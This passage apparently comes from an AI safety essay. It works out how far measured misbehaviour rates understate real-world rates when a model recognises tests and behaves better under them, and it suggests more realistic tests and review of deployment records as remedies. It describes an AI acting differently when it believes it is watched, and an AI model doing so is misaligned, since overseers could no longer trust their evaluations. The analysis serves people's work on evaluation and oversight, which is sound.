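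The size of the resulting bias is easy to work out. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate a when it classifies a situation as a test and at a rate b when it classifies it as real. It recognises a fraction r of tests and mistakes a fraction m of real situations for tests. Then

rate in tests = r × a + (1 − r) × b,

rate in real use = m × a + (1 − m) × b,

and the difference, real use minus tests, is (r − m) × (b − a).

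If a model's scores for "this is a test" follow normal distributions with equal variance in tests and in real situations, an AUC of 0.83 allows it to recognise 75% of tests while mistaking 25% of real situations for tests. If it then shows a behaviour 0.1% of the time when it judges that it is being tested and 5% of the time when it judges that it is not, testers would measure a rate of 1.3%, while the rate in use would be 3.8%. Running ten times as many tests would estimate the 1.3% more precisely but would not reduce the bias.

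The bias disappears if the model cannot tell the two apart (r = m) or behaves the same in both (a = b), so recognising a test does not by itself cause bias. Testers can measure r and m, but they cannot measure b directly if the model recognises every test, because no test produces the behaviour they want to observe. This is the overlap problem from importance weighting, where no weight can make up for a kind of case that the sample lacks.

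Developers can make tests more realistic, which brings r closer to m, or examine records of real use, which are samples from D′ itself. Serious misconduct may be rare, so finding it can take many records. If reviewers find no cases in 3,000 randomly chosen records, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, provided that they would recognise misconduct and that people keep using the model in the same way.
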